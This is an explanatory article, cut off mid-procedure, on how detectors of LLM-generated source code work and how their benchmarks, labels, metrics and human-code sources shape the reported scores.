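# Detecting LLM-generated source code: how the benchmarks are built and what their scores show

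## What code detectors are asked to do and how they work

A code detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a large language model wrote a piece of source code. Researchers began to build detectors specifically for code in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, because existing tools for essays and news stories did badly on programs. They test detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of code samples of known authorship with rules for scoring the detector's answers. The language model that wrote a sample is called its generator.

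Nearly all detectors compute a score for the code and compare it with a threshold. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose scores are small numbers around zero, higher when a model is more likely to have written the code. The team set the threshold at 0.0116, which only 1% of 2,031 human-written files exceeded. They also tried a looser threshold, 0.00081, which gave the most correct verdicts on their development data. A student's Python file that scored 0.009 would be classified as human-written under the first threshold and machine-written under the second. The looser threshold catches more machine-written code but also wrongly flags more human-written code. On 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, the share of wrongly flagged files rose from 0.60% to 4.73%.

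### Who wants the verdict

Most of the research papers mention teachers as potential users of detectors. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, suggest that a grader could treat the detector's estimate as one factor in marking an assignment. They also suggest that detectors could help forum moderators and code reviewers. Stack Overflow, the programmers' question site, banned answers from ChatGPT, and reviewers could inspect flagged changes first. Reviewers often worry about security. Ye, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, cite an early evaluation in which 40% of the programs that GitHub's Copilot assistant wrote contained dangerous vulnerabilities.

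The consequences of a detector's mistakes depend on how it is used. A reviewer who gets a false flag loses the time it takes to read one more change, whereas a student may face a misconduct hearing. A recruiter who sets a take-home programming test is in much the same position as a teacher. People who assemble code to train new models may want to leave out the output of older models, or at least know how much of it they have. They classify millions of files and look at almost none of them, so the overall error rate matters more to them than any single verdict.

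Researchers also use detectors to estimate how much code models write overall. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran existing detectors on code from October 2021 to October 2025 in eight repositories, including Kafka and Pandas. The share of code flagged fell over that period, even though Google estimated that models wrote 25% of its new code in 2024, and Microsoft estimated 20% to 30% for its repositories in 2025. Developers on the eight projects may have used models less over time, but it seems at least as likely that detectors with a fixed threshold missed code from newer models. Ji and colleagues had no labelled files to distinguish between these explanations, and they call their results a proxy.

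### The basic measures

Take an invented pile of 100 files, 20 of them machine-written, and a detector that produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 15 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Human-written | 4 (false positives) | 76 (true negatives) | 80 |

Suppose a detector checks 20 machine-written files and 80 human-written ones, and flags 15 of the first group and 4 of the second. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of machine-written files that it flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written files that it flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are machine-written, here 15 of 19, or 79%. A teacher looking at a flagged file wants to know the precision. Unlike the TPR and FPR, precision depends on how much of the code being checked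 is machine-written.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and comes to 0.77 here. It is low whenever precision or recall is low. Many benchmarks compute F1 for each class separately and average the results (macro F1), and some report the true-positive rate at a chosen threshold, such as the one that yields a 1% false-positive rate.

All of this treats machine-written code as the positive class. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2024) instead treats human-written code as positive, so its true-positive rate is the share of human-written code that a detector correctly labels as human. Its rates can't be compared directly with those from papers that treat machine-written code as positive.

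AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a random machine-written file scores higher than a random human-written one. Suppose three machine-written files score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two human-written files score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a machine-written file with a human-written one, and the machine-written file scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give human-written files the higher scores, which does happen with code.

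### Likelihood statistics

Likelihood detectors, the oldest family, need no labelled examples, only a language model to serve as a reference. A language model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a name, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The detector runs a file through the reference model and records how probable each actual token was, given the tokens before it. The assumption is that generators favour probable tokens, while people, who write with a particular purpose in mind, more often choose improbable ones.

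The simplest statistic is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens. Log-rank is the average logarithm of each token's rank among the model's candidates, where 1 is the most likely, so a low value suggests a machine. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its prediction across the candidates, regardless of which token the author chose.

A raw average has an obvious weakness. An unusual topic lowers it just as an unusual writer does. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, therefore compared each passage with what the model would have expected at the same positions:

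d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the passage x. To find μ and σ, the detector keeps the passage as context, draws a substitute for every token from the model's predictions at that position, and adds up the log-probabilities of the substitutes. It repeats this 10,000 times. The mean of the totals is μ and their standard deviation is σ, so d is how many standard deviations the real passage's log-probability is above the mean. If a passage has a log-probability of −200 and the draws average −230 with a standard deviation of 10, then d is 3. On news text, machine-written passages clustered around 3 and human-written ones near 0, and a user would set the threshold between them.

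The method takes all its draws from a single pass through the model. Its predecessor, DetectGPT, rewrote each passage about a hundred times and scored every rewrite separately. Bao and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 340 times over DetectGPT. Their accuracy results are now dated, and they concern prose written by generators from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

### Why code is harder than prose

Code provides less evidence for these statistics because the grammar of a programming language fixes many tokens. For example, a Python function definition starts with "def" and its first line ends in a colon. Using a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues found that more than 70% of code tokens had an entropy below 1, while the entropies of prose tokens varied much more. At a forced position, the real token and its substitutes all have probabilities close to 1, so the position adds almost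 nothing to log p(x) − μ in the formula for d. The evidence therefore has to come from the minority of tokens where the author had a choice.

Many projects also run a formatter, such as Black for Python or gofmt for Go, on every file. The formatter standardizes spacing and line breaks, which removes layout habits that might have helped identify the author.

There are only so many ways to write a short routine. Xu, Ni and colleagues give the example of a five-line Python function that rotates a point around the origin. ChatGPT's version has the same sine and cosine terms as the developer's, with the factors swapped. It also has a longer name ("rotate_coordinate" instead of "rotate"), declared types, and a library call to convert degrees into radians. People struggle to identify generated code from differences like these. Developers with three to five years of experience filled in 44 questionnaires,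 each with 20 functions stripped of their comments, and got about half of the answers right.

Comments are prose inside code, and they help considerably in distinguishing LLM-generated code from human-written code. The 2026 detector by Xu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.787 when it scored only comment tokens, compared with 0.744 when it scored only code tokens.

Ye and colleagues responded to the problem by dropping token probabilities. Their detector has a model rewrite the code several times and measures how similar the rewrites are to the original, on the hypothesis that a model changes machine-written code less than human-written code. With eight rewrites, the detector reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on a set of Python programming problems, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for the best likelihood statistics. The machine-written code came from models available in 2023, GPT-4 and older, so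 these scores are also out of date, but the explanation of why likelihood works poorly on code does not depend on them.

### Trained classifiers and feature counts

Other detectors learn from labelled examples. Most of them start from a code encoder, a model already trained on a large amount of source code that turns a snippet into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. CodeBERT is an early encoder. UniXcoder's pre-training also used comments and syntax trees, which represent a program's nested structure, such as which statements sit inside which loops and functions. ModernBERT is a more recent encoder.

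Fine-tuning works in roughly the same way for each encoder. The program splits the code into tokens and adds a marker at each end, the encoder turns the sequence into a vector, and a small classification layer turns the vector into a probability that the code is machine-written. Training adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit the labels. The detector usually labels code as machine-written when the probability is above 0.5. Encoders accept only a limited length, so a long file must be truncated or split into pieces whose scores are averaged. Xu and colleagues ran DroidDetect, a ModernBERT classifier, on the first 2,048 tokens of each file.

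CodeGPTSensor, the UniXcoder classifier that Xu, Ni and colleagues built, also has a contrastive training objective, which is meant to bring out small differences between similar functions. For a function f, the program runs the encoder twice with different random parts switched off, which yields two slightly different vectors, E and E⁺. It takes a third vector, E⁻, from a function of the other class. Training then minimises

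max(‖E − E⁺‖ − ‖E − E⁻‖ + ε, 0)

where the bars denote distance and the margin ε is 1. The expression reaches zero once the function of the other class lies farther from f than f's own near-copy does, by at least the margin. The effect is to push human-written and machine-written functions apart, even when they do the same job in almost the same words.

Feature-based detectors use measurements of the code instead of the encoder's vector. These include line lengths, the number of blank lines, the length of names, the depth of the syntax tree, and the number of separate paths through the code. A simple classifier such as logistic regression then weighs the measurements. This approach is attractive because a person can check which measurements produced a verdict. Suh and colleagues tried classifiers on such code metrics, classifiers on vectors computed from syntax trees, and fine-tuned language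 models. The best reached an F1 score of 82.55 out of 100 on code from 2023 and 2024 generators.

A detector can also combine families. *CodeVision* (Xu and Sheng, 2025) computes the log-probability of every token, as in the first family, and arranges the values in a grid that follows the lines and columns of the program. It then trains image classifiers on the grids, as in the second family. The grid preserves indentation and line breaks, which are lost when the log-probabilities are averaged into a single number.

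### Subtracting one likelihood from another

The detector from the opening example combines likelihood and training in another way. Xu and colleagues took a code model with 1.5 billion parameters, left its weights alone, and trained two adapters for it, each a small set of extra weights. One adapter practised predicting the next token on 6,001 machine-written files and the other on their 6,001 human-written counterparts. Neither learned to classify anything. For each token of a new file, the detector computes

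s = log p_ai − log p_hum

where p_ai is the token's probability under the machine-side adapter and p_hum its probability under the human-side one. The file's score is the average of s over all its tokens.

Some invented probabilities illustrate the subtraction. The colon at the end of a function's first line might have a probability of 0.99 under both adapters, so s is 0. An odd text string might have a probability of 0.001 under both, so s is again 0, although a detector with a single reference model would treat that string as strong evidence of a human author. A variable name with a probability of 0.20 under the machine-side adapter and 0.05 under the human-side one gets s = log 4, or about 1.39. The subtraction cancels whatever makes a token easy or hard to predict under both adapters, so the score reflects the difference between the two kinds of author. Most tokens in a program contribute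 very little, so a file's average stays close to zero, which is why a threshold as small as 0.0116 makes sense.

The team also tested the two halves of the score separately, using the unadapted model as a midpoint. The machine half, log p_ai − log p_base, has an AUROC of 0.773, and the human half, log p_base − log p_hum, has an AUROC of 0.506, which is about chance. Adding the two raises the AUROC to 0.838 and, at a 1% false-positive rate, raises the share of machine-written files caught from 18.9% with the machine half alone to 47.1%. The human half evidently measures how predictable a file is for code of its kind, which doesn't by itself indicate who wrote the file but helps correct for variation that distorts the machine half. With nothing subtracted, log p_ai has an AUROC of 0.522.

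The same experiments compare all the families on code from current generators: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. The middle column below covers files that a model wrote in full from a written specification. The right-hand column averages results over six kinds of test file. In three of these, the model completed, refactored or filled in human-written code.

| Detector | Family | AUROC, whole files | AUROC, average |
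|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | likelihood | 0.415 | 0.488 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | likelihood | 0.376 | 0.481 |
| Nine whitespace counts | features | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| CodeBERT | trained classifier | 0.943 | 0.791 |
| UniXcoder | trained classifier | 0.963 | 0.817 |
| DroidDetect | trained classifier | 0.965 | 0.801 |
| Likelihood ratio | likelihood and training | 0.964 | 0.838 |

The likelihood statistics have AUROCs below 0.5 on whole files. They assume that machine-written code is more predictable to the reference model than human-written code, but on these files it was, if anything, less predictable. Counting indentation and blank lines works better. The trained detectors do far better still, but they had all learned from files produced by the same four generators in the same way, and their scores drop on other collections. On whole files, the ratio is no better than a good classifier by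 AUROC, but it does better at a strict threshold. Averaged over the six kinds of file, it catches 47.1% of the machine-written ones at a 1% false-positive rate, while DroidDetect catches 36.1%. An ordinary classifier built on the same underlying model and trained on the same files catches 30.5%, and this is the most informative comparison because only the form of the score differs.

### From text detectors to large collections

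The first attempts to detect LLM-generated code used detectors made for prose. In *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues (2023) tested GPTZero and OpenAI's text classifier on Java snippets, and the two got 64 and 61 out of 100 right. Their own detector, GPTSniffer, was a CodeBERT model fine-tuned on solutions to textbook exercises, 601 by people and 609 by ChatGPT. It made no mistakes on held-out exercises in six of the eight ways they prepared the data. Its accuracy on snippets from unrelated sources was 0.62, because it flagged three quarters of the human-written ones as ChatGPT's. CodeGPTSensor followed in 2024 with a far larger dataset, HMCorp, which has 288,508 Python pairs and 222,335 Java pairs, each made up of a function from GitHub and ChatGPT's version of it. CodeGPTSensor outperformed every detector it was compared with, including GPTSniffer. But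 all the generated code in HMCorp came from one model, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT in April 2023.

A detector trained on only one model's output may learn little beyond that model's patterns, and GPTSniffer did not generalise when Suh and colleagues tested it on four generators and three programming languages. Newer collections cover many generators and more kinds of authorship. DroidCollection (2025), the benchmark that DroidDetect comes from, sorts files into human-written, machine-generated, machine-refined and adversarial (machine-written code made to pass as human). AICD Bench (2026) is designed to test detectors on data unlike their training data. HybridCodeAuthorship (2026) labels every line in files that people and models wrote together, and at least half of the machine-written stretches are no more than two lines long.

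## What counts as machine-written: labels and units

The oldest benchmarks have two labels, human-written and machine-written, and assume that every sample has one author. GPTSniffer's exercises and HMCorp's function pairs fit that assumption, because ChatGPT wrote each machine-written sample from start to finish. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two labels for the first of its three tasks. For that task, it trains detectors on contest-style code in Python, Java and C++, then tests them on similar code, on other languages, on research code and general software, and on those new kinds of code in other languages. Every detector it trained did worse than random guessing.

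Two labels, human and machine, are not enough for files that a person and a model both worked on. *Droid* (Orel, Paul et al., 2025), the paper that introduced DroidCollection, adds a third label, machine-refined, for human code that a model has worked on. The model may continue a file from its opening lines, fill a gap in the middle, or rewrite the whole file, sometimes with an instruction to optimise it. A fourth label, adversarial, covers code from a model that was prompted to write like a human or given extra training to make its output more like human answers. Since a model wrote all the adversarial code, this label records how someone prompted or trained the model, not who wrote the code.

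DroidDetect scores lower when it has more labels to choose from. The smaller version's weighted F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) is 99.18 out of 100 with two labels, 94.36 with three and 92.95 with four. Some drop is inevitable because each added label allows new errors, but most of the drop comes with the third label.

AICD Bench's Task 3 has the same four classes and uses "hybrid" for human-written code that a model has rewritten or completed. SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, uses nearly the same four in its 2026 contest on machine-generated code, and describes hybrid code as human-written and then adjusted by a model. In all three descriptions the person writes first, so none covers a model's draft that a person then corrects, although many people use assistants that way.

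### The same predictions under different labels

ModernBERT was the best of the detectors that Orel and colleagues trained for Task 3. Its verdicts, as percentages of each true class, were:

| True label | Called machine | Called hybrid | Called adversarial | Called human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 7.4 | 14.6 | 1.3 | 76.7 |
| Machine-generated | 78.1 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Hybrid | 58.1 | 39.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
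| Adversarial | 18.6 | 1.9 | 72.2 | 7.3 |

The same predictions from a detector can give different scores depending on which labels a user merges. With four separate labels (human-written, machine-generated, hybrid and adversarial), the detector gets 39.1% of the hybrid samples right. A user who only wants to know whether a model had any part in the code can merge the last three labels into one. The detector is then right about 97.8% of the hybrid samples, but it wrongly flags 23.3% of the human-written ones. A user who wants to flag only code that a model wrote in full can merge machine-generated with adversarial and treat hybrid code as negative. The detector then wrongly flags 58.7% of the hybrid samples but only 8.7% of the human-written ones.

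Calling those hybrid samples machine-generated may not be a mistake. Most of the errors were on programs from Swallow Code, a collection that a Llama model produced by rewriting human-written programs. Xu and colleagues also had models reimplement human-written files, and they count the results as machine-written throughout. A detector that labels such rewrites machine-written is therefore marked correct on their benchmark but wrong on the one with hybrid samples.

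### Which model wrote it

Task 2 of AICD Bench is to identify which family of models produced the code. The 12 classes are human, DeepSeek, Qwen, Yi, StarCoder, Gemma, Phi, Llama, Granite, Mistral, OpenAI and Gemini. The 11 machine classes cover 77 generators, and some of the test code comes from generators that were absent from training but belong to a known family. Orel and colleagues chose families because the number of individual models keeps growing. In SemEval, by contrast, entrants have to name the specific model.

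ModernBERT was again the best detector, with a macro F1 of 32.84 out of 100, compared with 5.69 for guessing. It correctly labelled 80.7% of the OpenAI samples, but that family contains only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It assigned 7.0% of the DeepSeek samples to the right family but 85.5% to some machine family, which would be correct if the only labels were human and machine. It also labelled more than half of the Gemini samples as Gemma, which the task treats as a separate family although Google makes both. That confusion would hardly matter to someone checking whether an employee used an unapproved supplier. A more serious error is that it labelled 47.6% of StarCoder's output as human-written.

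### Lines, blocks and the AI ratio

Xu and colleagues use a label with a very low bar. A file is AI-involved if a language model generated any part of it, and human-written only if a person wrote all of it. To say where the machine-written part is, they start from characters:

- The ground truth for a mixed file is a set of character intervals that cover the machine-written text.
- A line is an AI line if at least one of its characters falls inside an interval.
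- The AI ratio, ρ, is the number of AI lines divided by the number of all lines, including blank ones.
- A block is a run of K consecutive lines, counted from the top of the file, with K equal to 8 or 16. The last block keeps whatever lines remain.
- A block is positive if it contains at least one AI line.

A file that a model wrote in full has ρ = 1. The "any" in the rules for lines and blocks means that larger units are more often positive. In the team's three kinds of mixed file, the share of positive units was:

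| Kind of file | Lines | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 16 | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model completed a human beginning | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.8% | 100% |
| Model filled gaps | 45.3% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 100% |
| Model refactored human code | 33.4% | 65.5% | 76.2% | 100% |

As blocks get larger, the share labeled machine-written rises fastest in refactored files, where the typical machine-written stretch is two lines long and a few scattered changes are enough to make most blocks positive. A program that flagged everything in those files would have a precision of 33% on lines and 76% on 16-line blocks. Precision or F1 scores therefore can't be compared across different units. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) scores detectors on both lines and larger chunks of the same Python files. The best detector had an F1 of 0.56 on lines and 0.48 on chunks.

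Xu and colleagues found that dividing files into one block per declaration, such as a function or method, fitted their data worse than using blocks of fixed length, even though fixed-length blocks cut through functions. In the typical completed file, entirely machine-written blocks held 11.8% of the AI lines when the file was divided by declaration, compared with 92.3% for blocks of 8 lines. More than half of all lines lay between declarations, and these ended up in long blocks that mixed human and machine code. None of the 688 machine-written stretches in gap-filled Python files coincided with a declaration, but the team had placed the gaps to reach a target AI ratio, without regard to where functions began. Declarations might well be the better unit in an editor, where people often ask for a whole function.

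### Functions and classes

Many benchmarks contain neither whole files nor lines, but single functions. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, in *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, compared functions with classes, which bundle several functions (called methods) with the data they share. A reviewer of a small change usually looks at functions, while someone auditing a codebase looks at classes or files. The team took 14,485 functions and 11,913 classes from open-source Python projects and gave four models the description at the top of each one, with a request to write the code. They then computed 18 metrics for each function and 39 for each class, such as line counts and nesting depth, and trained a separate classifier for each model and unit. They also ran the prose detector GPTZero. The AUROCs were:

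| Generator | Metrics, functions | Metrics, classes | GPTZero, functions | GPTZero, classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.961 | 0.887 | 0.698 | 0.526 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.795 | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.681 | 0.830 | 0.707 | 0.624 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.714 | 0.806 | 0.760 | 0.658 |

Classifiers using the metrics detected generated classes more easily than generated functions for every generator except GPT-3.5. Rahman and colleagues conclude that newer models write functions that closely resemble human code, but organise classes in ways that are easier to tell apart. GPTZero did worse on classes for all four generators, which makes this conclusion less convincing. The class-level classifiers also used 9 to 12 metrics after the team removed redundant ones, compared with 6 for functions, so the improvement may come from the extra metrics as much as from the code.

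The classifiers also relied on different metrics at each level. Comment metrics accounted for an average of 44.9% of total importance for functions and 24.9% for classes, where line counts, blank lines and the number of methods mattered more. The team measured the overlap between two classifiers by dividing the number of metrics both used by the number that at least one used. Overlap averaged 0.099 between the function and class classifiers for the same generator, about what chance would give. Between classifiers for different generators at the same level, it averaged 0.690 for functions and 0.855 for classes. The figure of 0.099 exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because "blank lines" in a function and "average blank lines" per method in a class count as unrelated metrics. Even so, a classifier built for functions can't be run on classes unchanged, because many of its inputs have a different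 meaning there or don't exist.

### One file under every definition

In an invented example, a 40-line file contains a class with three methods. A model filled in lines 21 to 28, in the middle of the second method, and a person wrote the rest, so the AI ratio is 8/40, or 0.20. The person then renames a variable on three of the generated lines, deletes line 24, and types a new line in its place. The three lines with the renamed variable still count as AI lines because some of the model's characters remain on each. Line 24 now counts as human-written, so the ratio falls to 7/40, or 0.175.

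| Scheme or unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Two labels | neither fits, unless the benchmark has a rule for mixed files |
| DroidCollection, three labels | machine-refined |
| AICD Bench Task 3 | hybrid |
| AICD Bench Task 2 | no class fits |
| AI-involved | positive |
| Class, by the "any" rule | positive |
| Methods, by the "any" rule | 1 of 3 positive |
| Blocks of 16 | 1 of 3 positive |
| Blocks of 8 | 2 of 5 positive |
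| Lines | 7 of 40 positive |

The eight generated lines cross the boundary between the third and fourth 8-line blocks, so both blocks are positive. If the model had filled in lines 17 to 24 instead, only one block would be positive. If the person had retyped all eight lines while looking at the model's suggestion, the character intervals would be empty and the file would count as human-written, even though the idea came from the model.

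### Hard cases

A file counts as AI-involved even if an editor's AI assistant completes only a single token, such as the name of a function. In a 40-line file, the AI ratio would then be 0.025. The completed and gap-filled files that Xu and colleagues built start at 0.05, so they leave out this case, although the definition covers it. Editors were completing names from a list long before language models existed, and if the same token came from such a list, the file would stay human-written.

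Running a formatter such as Black, which also isn't a language model, doesn't change a file's label under any of the schemes, but it can change the AI ratio. If the formatter splits one generated line of the example file into four, the ratio rises from 7/40 (0.175) to 10/43 (0.23), even though who wrote the code hasn't changed.

Translation is harder to classify. If a person writes a program in Java and a model translates it into Python, every character of the Python file comes from the model, so the AI ratio is 1. AICD Bench would presumably label the file hybrid, since a model rewrote human-written code. If the program was a student's answer to an exercise meant to test problem-solving, the teacher might reasonably regard the Python file as the student's own work.

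Much the same happens when a model tidies a person's code. DroidCollection would label the result machine-refined, however light the changes. If the model renames a variable that appears on 15 of the file's 40 lines, the AI ratio is 0.375, even though the program behaves as it did before. Xu and colleagues say their label covers code that a model "generated or substantially modified", but their rule for lines sets no minimum amount of change.

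### Identical code with two labels

A person and a model sometimes write identical code. Rahman and colleagues give as examples a getter (a method that only returns a stored value), a wrapper around a sort function, and a standard string-formatting routine. Each has so few natural implementations that a model can produce the human version without having seen it. In a dataset of human and machine pairs, the identical code then appears once under each label. Xu and colleagues list such pairs as known label noise among the limitations of their data.

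When a human-written sample and a machine-written sample are identical, both labels are correct. This differs from ordinary mislabelling, which better records could fix. For example, Orel and colleagues acknowledge that some of DroidCollection's human-written samples may have come from coding assistants, and those labels could be corrected if the samples' origins were better recorded.

A detector computes its score from the text, so identical texts get identical scores. Wherever the threshold lies, the detector is right about one member of the pair and wrong about the other. Suppose that a share c of the human-written samples and an equal share of the machine-written ones consist of the same texts, and that a detector separates everything else perfectly. If the two classes are the same size, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − c/2. Flagging a shared text raises the true-positive and false-positive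 rates by the same amount, so

TPR ≤ 1 − c + FPR

The maximum AUROC is 1 − c²/2, because the detector can fail only on comparisons between two shared texts, and half of those count as correct. With c at 4%, the maximum accuracy is 98%, the maximum true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is 97%, and the maximum AUROC is 0.9992. A dataset can therefore contain a fair number of these pairs with almost no effect on AUROC.

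More context can raise these limits, but a larger detector or more training data can't. Identical lines, such as a closing bracket or "return result", very often appear under both labels, and a detector that reads each line alone can't tell them apart. The line-level detector that Xu and colleagues built also reads the rest of the file, so it can give the same line different scores in different places. When two whole files are identical, only a record from outside the file, such as an editor's log of accepted suggestions, could show which one a model wrote.

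## Collecting code known to be human-written

Public code rarely comes with a log from the editor it was written in, so benchmark builders infer human authorship from a sample's source and publication date. Most draw on the same few collections, some of which include docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function or class.

| Collection | Year | Contents | Typical code |
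|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet | 2019 | Functions from GitHub projects in six languages | Parts of working projects, with docstrings |
| CodeNet | 2021 | Answers to programming problems, mainly from the sites AtCoder and AIZU | Short, self-contained programs |
| The Stack | 2023 | Public code for training models | Web servers, firmware, game engines |
| StarCoderData | 2023 | Code drawn from The Stack | As in The Stack |
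| The Vault | 2023 | Functions and classes drawn from The Stack | Code with docstrings or comments |
| Codeforces, LeetCode | still growing | Answers to contest and practice problems | Short, self-contained programs |
| ObscuraCoder | 2025 | Repositories released with research papers | Step-by-step scripts with few reusable parts |
| The Heap | 2025 | Code under restrictive licences, with no overlap with The Stack | General project code |

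The listed sources are not all independent. DroidCollection takes its general-purpose code mainly from StarCoderData and The Vault, which both come from The Stack. Its contest code comes partly from *CoDet-M4*, an earlier benchmark that members of the same team (Orel, Azizov and Nakov, 2025) assembled from GitHub, Codeforces and LeetCode.

Contest sites are attractive sources because they run every answer against test cases, so a benchmark builder can tell which programs work. CoDet-M4 has 103,792 human-written Codeforces solutions to 2,523 problems, or about 41 per problem. Human-written LeetCode solutions were much scarcer, and in the training data machine-written LeetCode samples outnumber them by 138,040 to 10,922. In the Codeforces part of the training data, human-written samples outnumber machine-written ones by 82,695 to 23,265. A detector could therefore do fairly well by recognising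 which site a sample came from.

Student submissions are largely absent from the benchmarks, although teachers are among the most frequently mentioned users of detectors. DroidCollection, AICD Bench, CoDet-M4 and HybridCodeAuthorship list no coursework collections among their sources. CodeNet probably contains some students' answers, because it includes submissions to AIZU, an online judge run by a Japanese university, but those weren't written for a teacher's assignment.

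### The trouble with old code

Code from before GitHub released Copilot in 2021 is almost certainly human-written. Orel and colleagues chose CodeSearchNet for CoDet-M4 because it dates from 2019. That date applies to the Python and Java samples they took from CodeSearchNet, but not to most of the 15,568 C++ samples, which they collected through GitHub's interface because CodeSearchNet has no C++. It doesn't apply to the contest solutions either, since Codeforces and LeetCode still accept new ones. CodeNet, from 2021, is nearly as safe as CodeSearchNet, but a collection from 2023 could include up to two years of code written with Copilot.

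The age of the code also causes problems. For HybridCodeAuthorship, Patterson and colleagues took 4,814 Python files from CodeSearchNet and tried to run the tests that came with them. They needed Python 2.7, 3.6 and 3.12 to match when the files were written. Many tests still failed, often because a library was no longer available or a repository had disappeared.

Python 2.7 allows "print x" without brackets, while Python 3 requires "print(x)", which is what current generators write. A detector trained on old human code and new machine-written code could learn that missing brackets indicate a human author. That rule would raise its benchmark score but would be useless for judging a student who writes Python 3. Changes in libraries and coding habits can mislead a detector in the same way, and they are harder to spot than syntax changes.

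Old public code has also had years to enter the training data of code models. DroidCollection, for example, takes human code from StarCoderData, the collection used to train the original StarCoder model, and uses StarCoder as one of its generators. A model asked for its own version of a program it has memorised may reproduce the original, so that the same text appears under both the human and machine labels. Memorisation also misleads likelihood detectors, because a human program is very predictable to a reference model that has memorised it.

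### How much recent code is machine-written

Recent code avoids these problems, but models write a growing share of it. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier on Python functions and applied it to 31 million functions that GitHub users had written or largely rewritten between 2019 and 2024. After correcting for error rates measured on labelled functions, they estimated that models wrote 30.1% of the functions from US contributors in December 2024. The estimates for five other countries ranged from 24.3% in Germany to 11.7% in China. Ji and colleagues found the opposite trend, with existing detectors flagging a falling share of the code in eight repositories.

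Daniotti and colleagues had the same dating problem as the benchmark builders because their examples of human code were functions from 2018. Their classifier could therefore mistake newer human habits for signs of a model. To reduce this risk, they added functions from HumanEval, a later set of programming problems with human solutions, but it has only 164 problems. The timing of the results is more reassuring, because the estimated share of model-written code in the US was zero in 2020 and rose sharply soon after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A slow change in human style would have produced a gradual rise.

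The figures for 2026 are higher, but they count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub found an AI agent had written the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September, up from 17% in March. The share of generated lines could be lower or higher, because a person may rewrite much of an agent's draft, and a pull request that a person opens may contain a lot of generated code.

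In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for traces of AI use in the pull requests of leading open-source AI projects. They found none in the first quarter of 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 they found traces in 17% of pull requests, a figure they describe as a minimum. ChatGPT had already been out for more than a year by early 2024, so developers were probably using AI tools then that left no trace.

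If a benchmark builder collects recent code and deletes whatever AI tools have marked as theirs, the output of tools that leave few or no marks will remain and be labeled human. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of evidence: special accounts, phrases in the messages that accompany changes, additions to an author's name, and configuration files. They found 850,157 commits (saved sets of changes) by Anthropic's Claude Code up to October 2025, but a search for the agent's account alone found only 28,154 of these (3.3%). Copilot's configuration file was present in 92,276 projects in December 2024, but Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. The editors Cursor and Windsurf left no traces in commits.

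### What wrong labels do to a score

Mislabelled samples do the most harm at strict thresholds. Suppose that a share e of the samples labelled human are really machine-written, and that they resemble the samples labelled machine-written. The false-positive rate that the benchmark reports is then

measured FPR = (1 − e) × true FPR + e × TPR

With e at 10%, a detector that made no mistakes would appear to have a false-positive rate of 10%. To bring the measured rate down to 1%, the user would have to raise the threshold until the detector missed most machine-written code, because the formula limits the true-positive rate to 0.01/e:

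| Share of human labels that are wrong | Highest TPR at a measured 1% FPR | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.995 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.975 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.95 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 0.85 |

The AUROC limit is 1 − e/2, since the detector can only guess when it compares a machine-written sample with a mislabelled one.

DroidDetect could not score more than 99 out of 100 with two labels if DroidCollection contained many mislabelled samples of this kind. DroidCollection may contain very few, but it may also contain some mislabelled samples that don't resemble its machine-written ones, such as files in which Copilot supplied a few lines. A detector trained on such files under the human label would learn to classify them as human, and the benchmark would count that as correct.

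### Dropping the samples a detector is unsure about

Orel and colleagues didn't filter DroidCollection's human code by date. Instead, they tried to remove the doubtful samples with a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout means switching off random parts of a neural network. Normally this happens only during training, but Monte Carlo dropout also uses it when the network makes predictions. The procedure is as follows:

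1. Train a detector on the data as it stands.
2. Run the detector several times on each sample labelled human, with different parts switched off each time.
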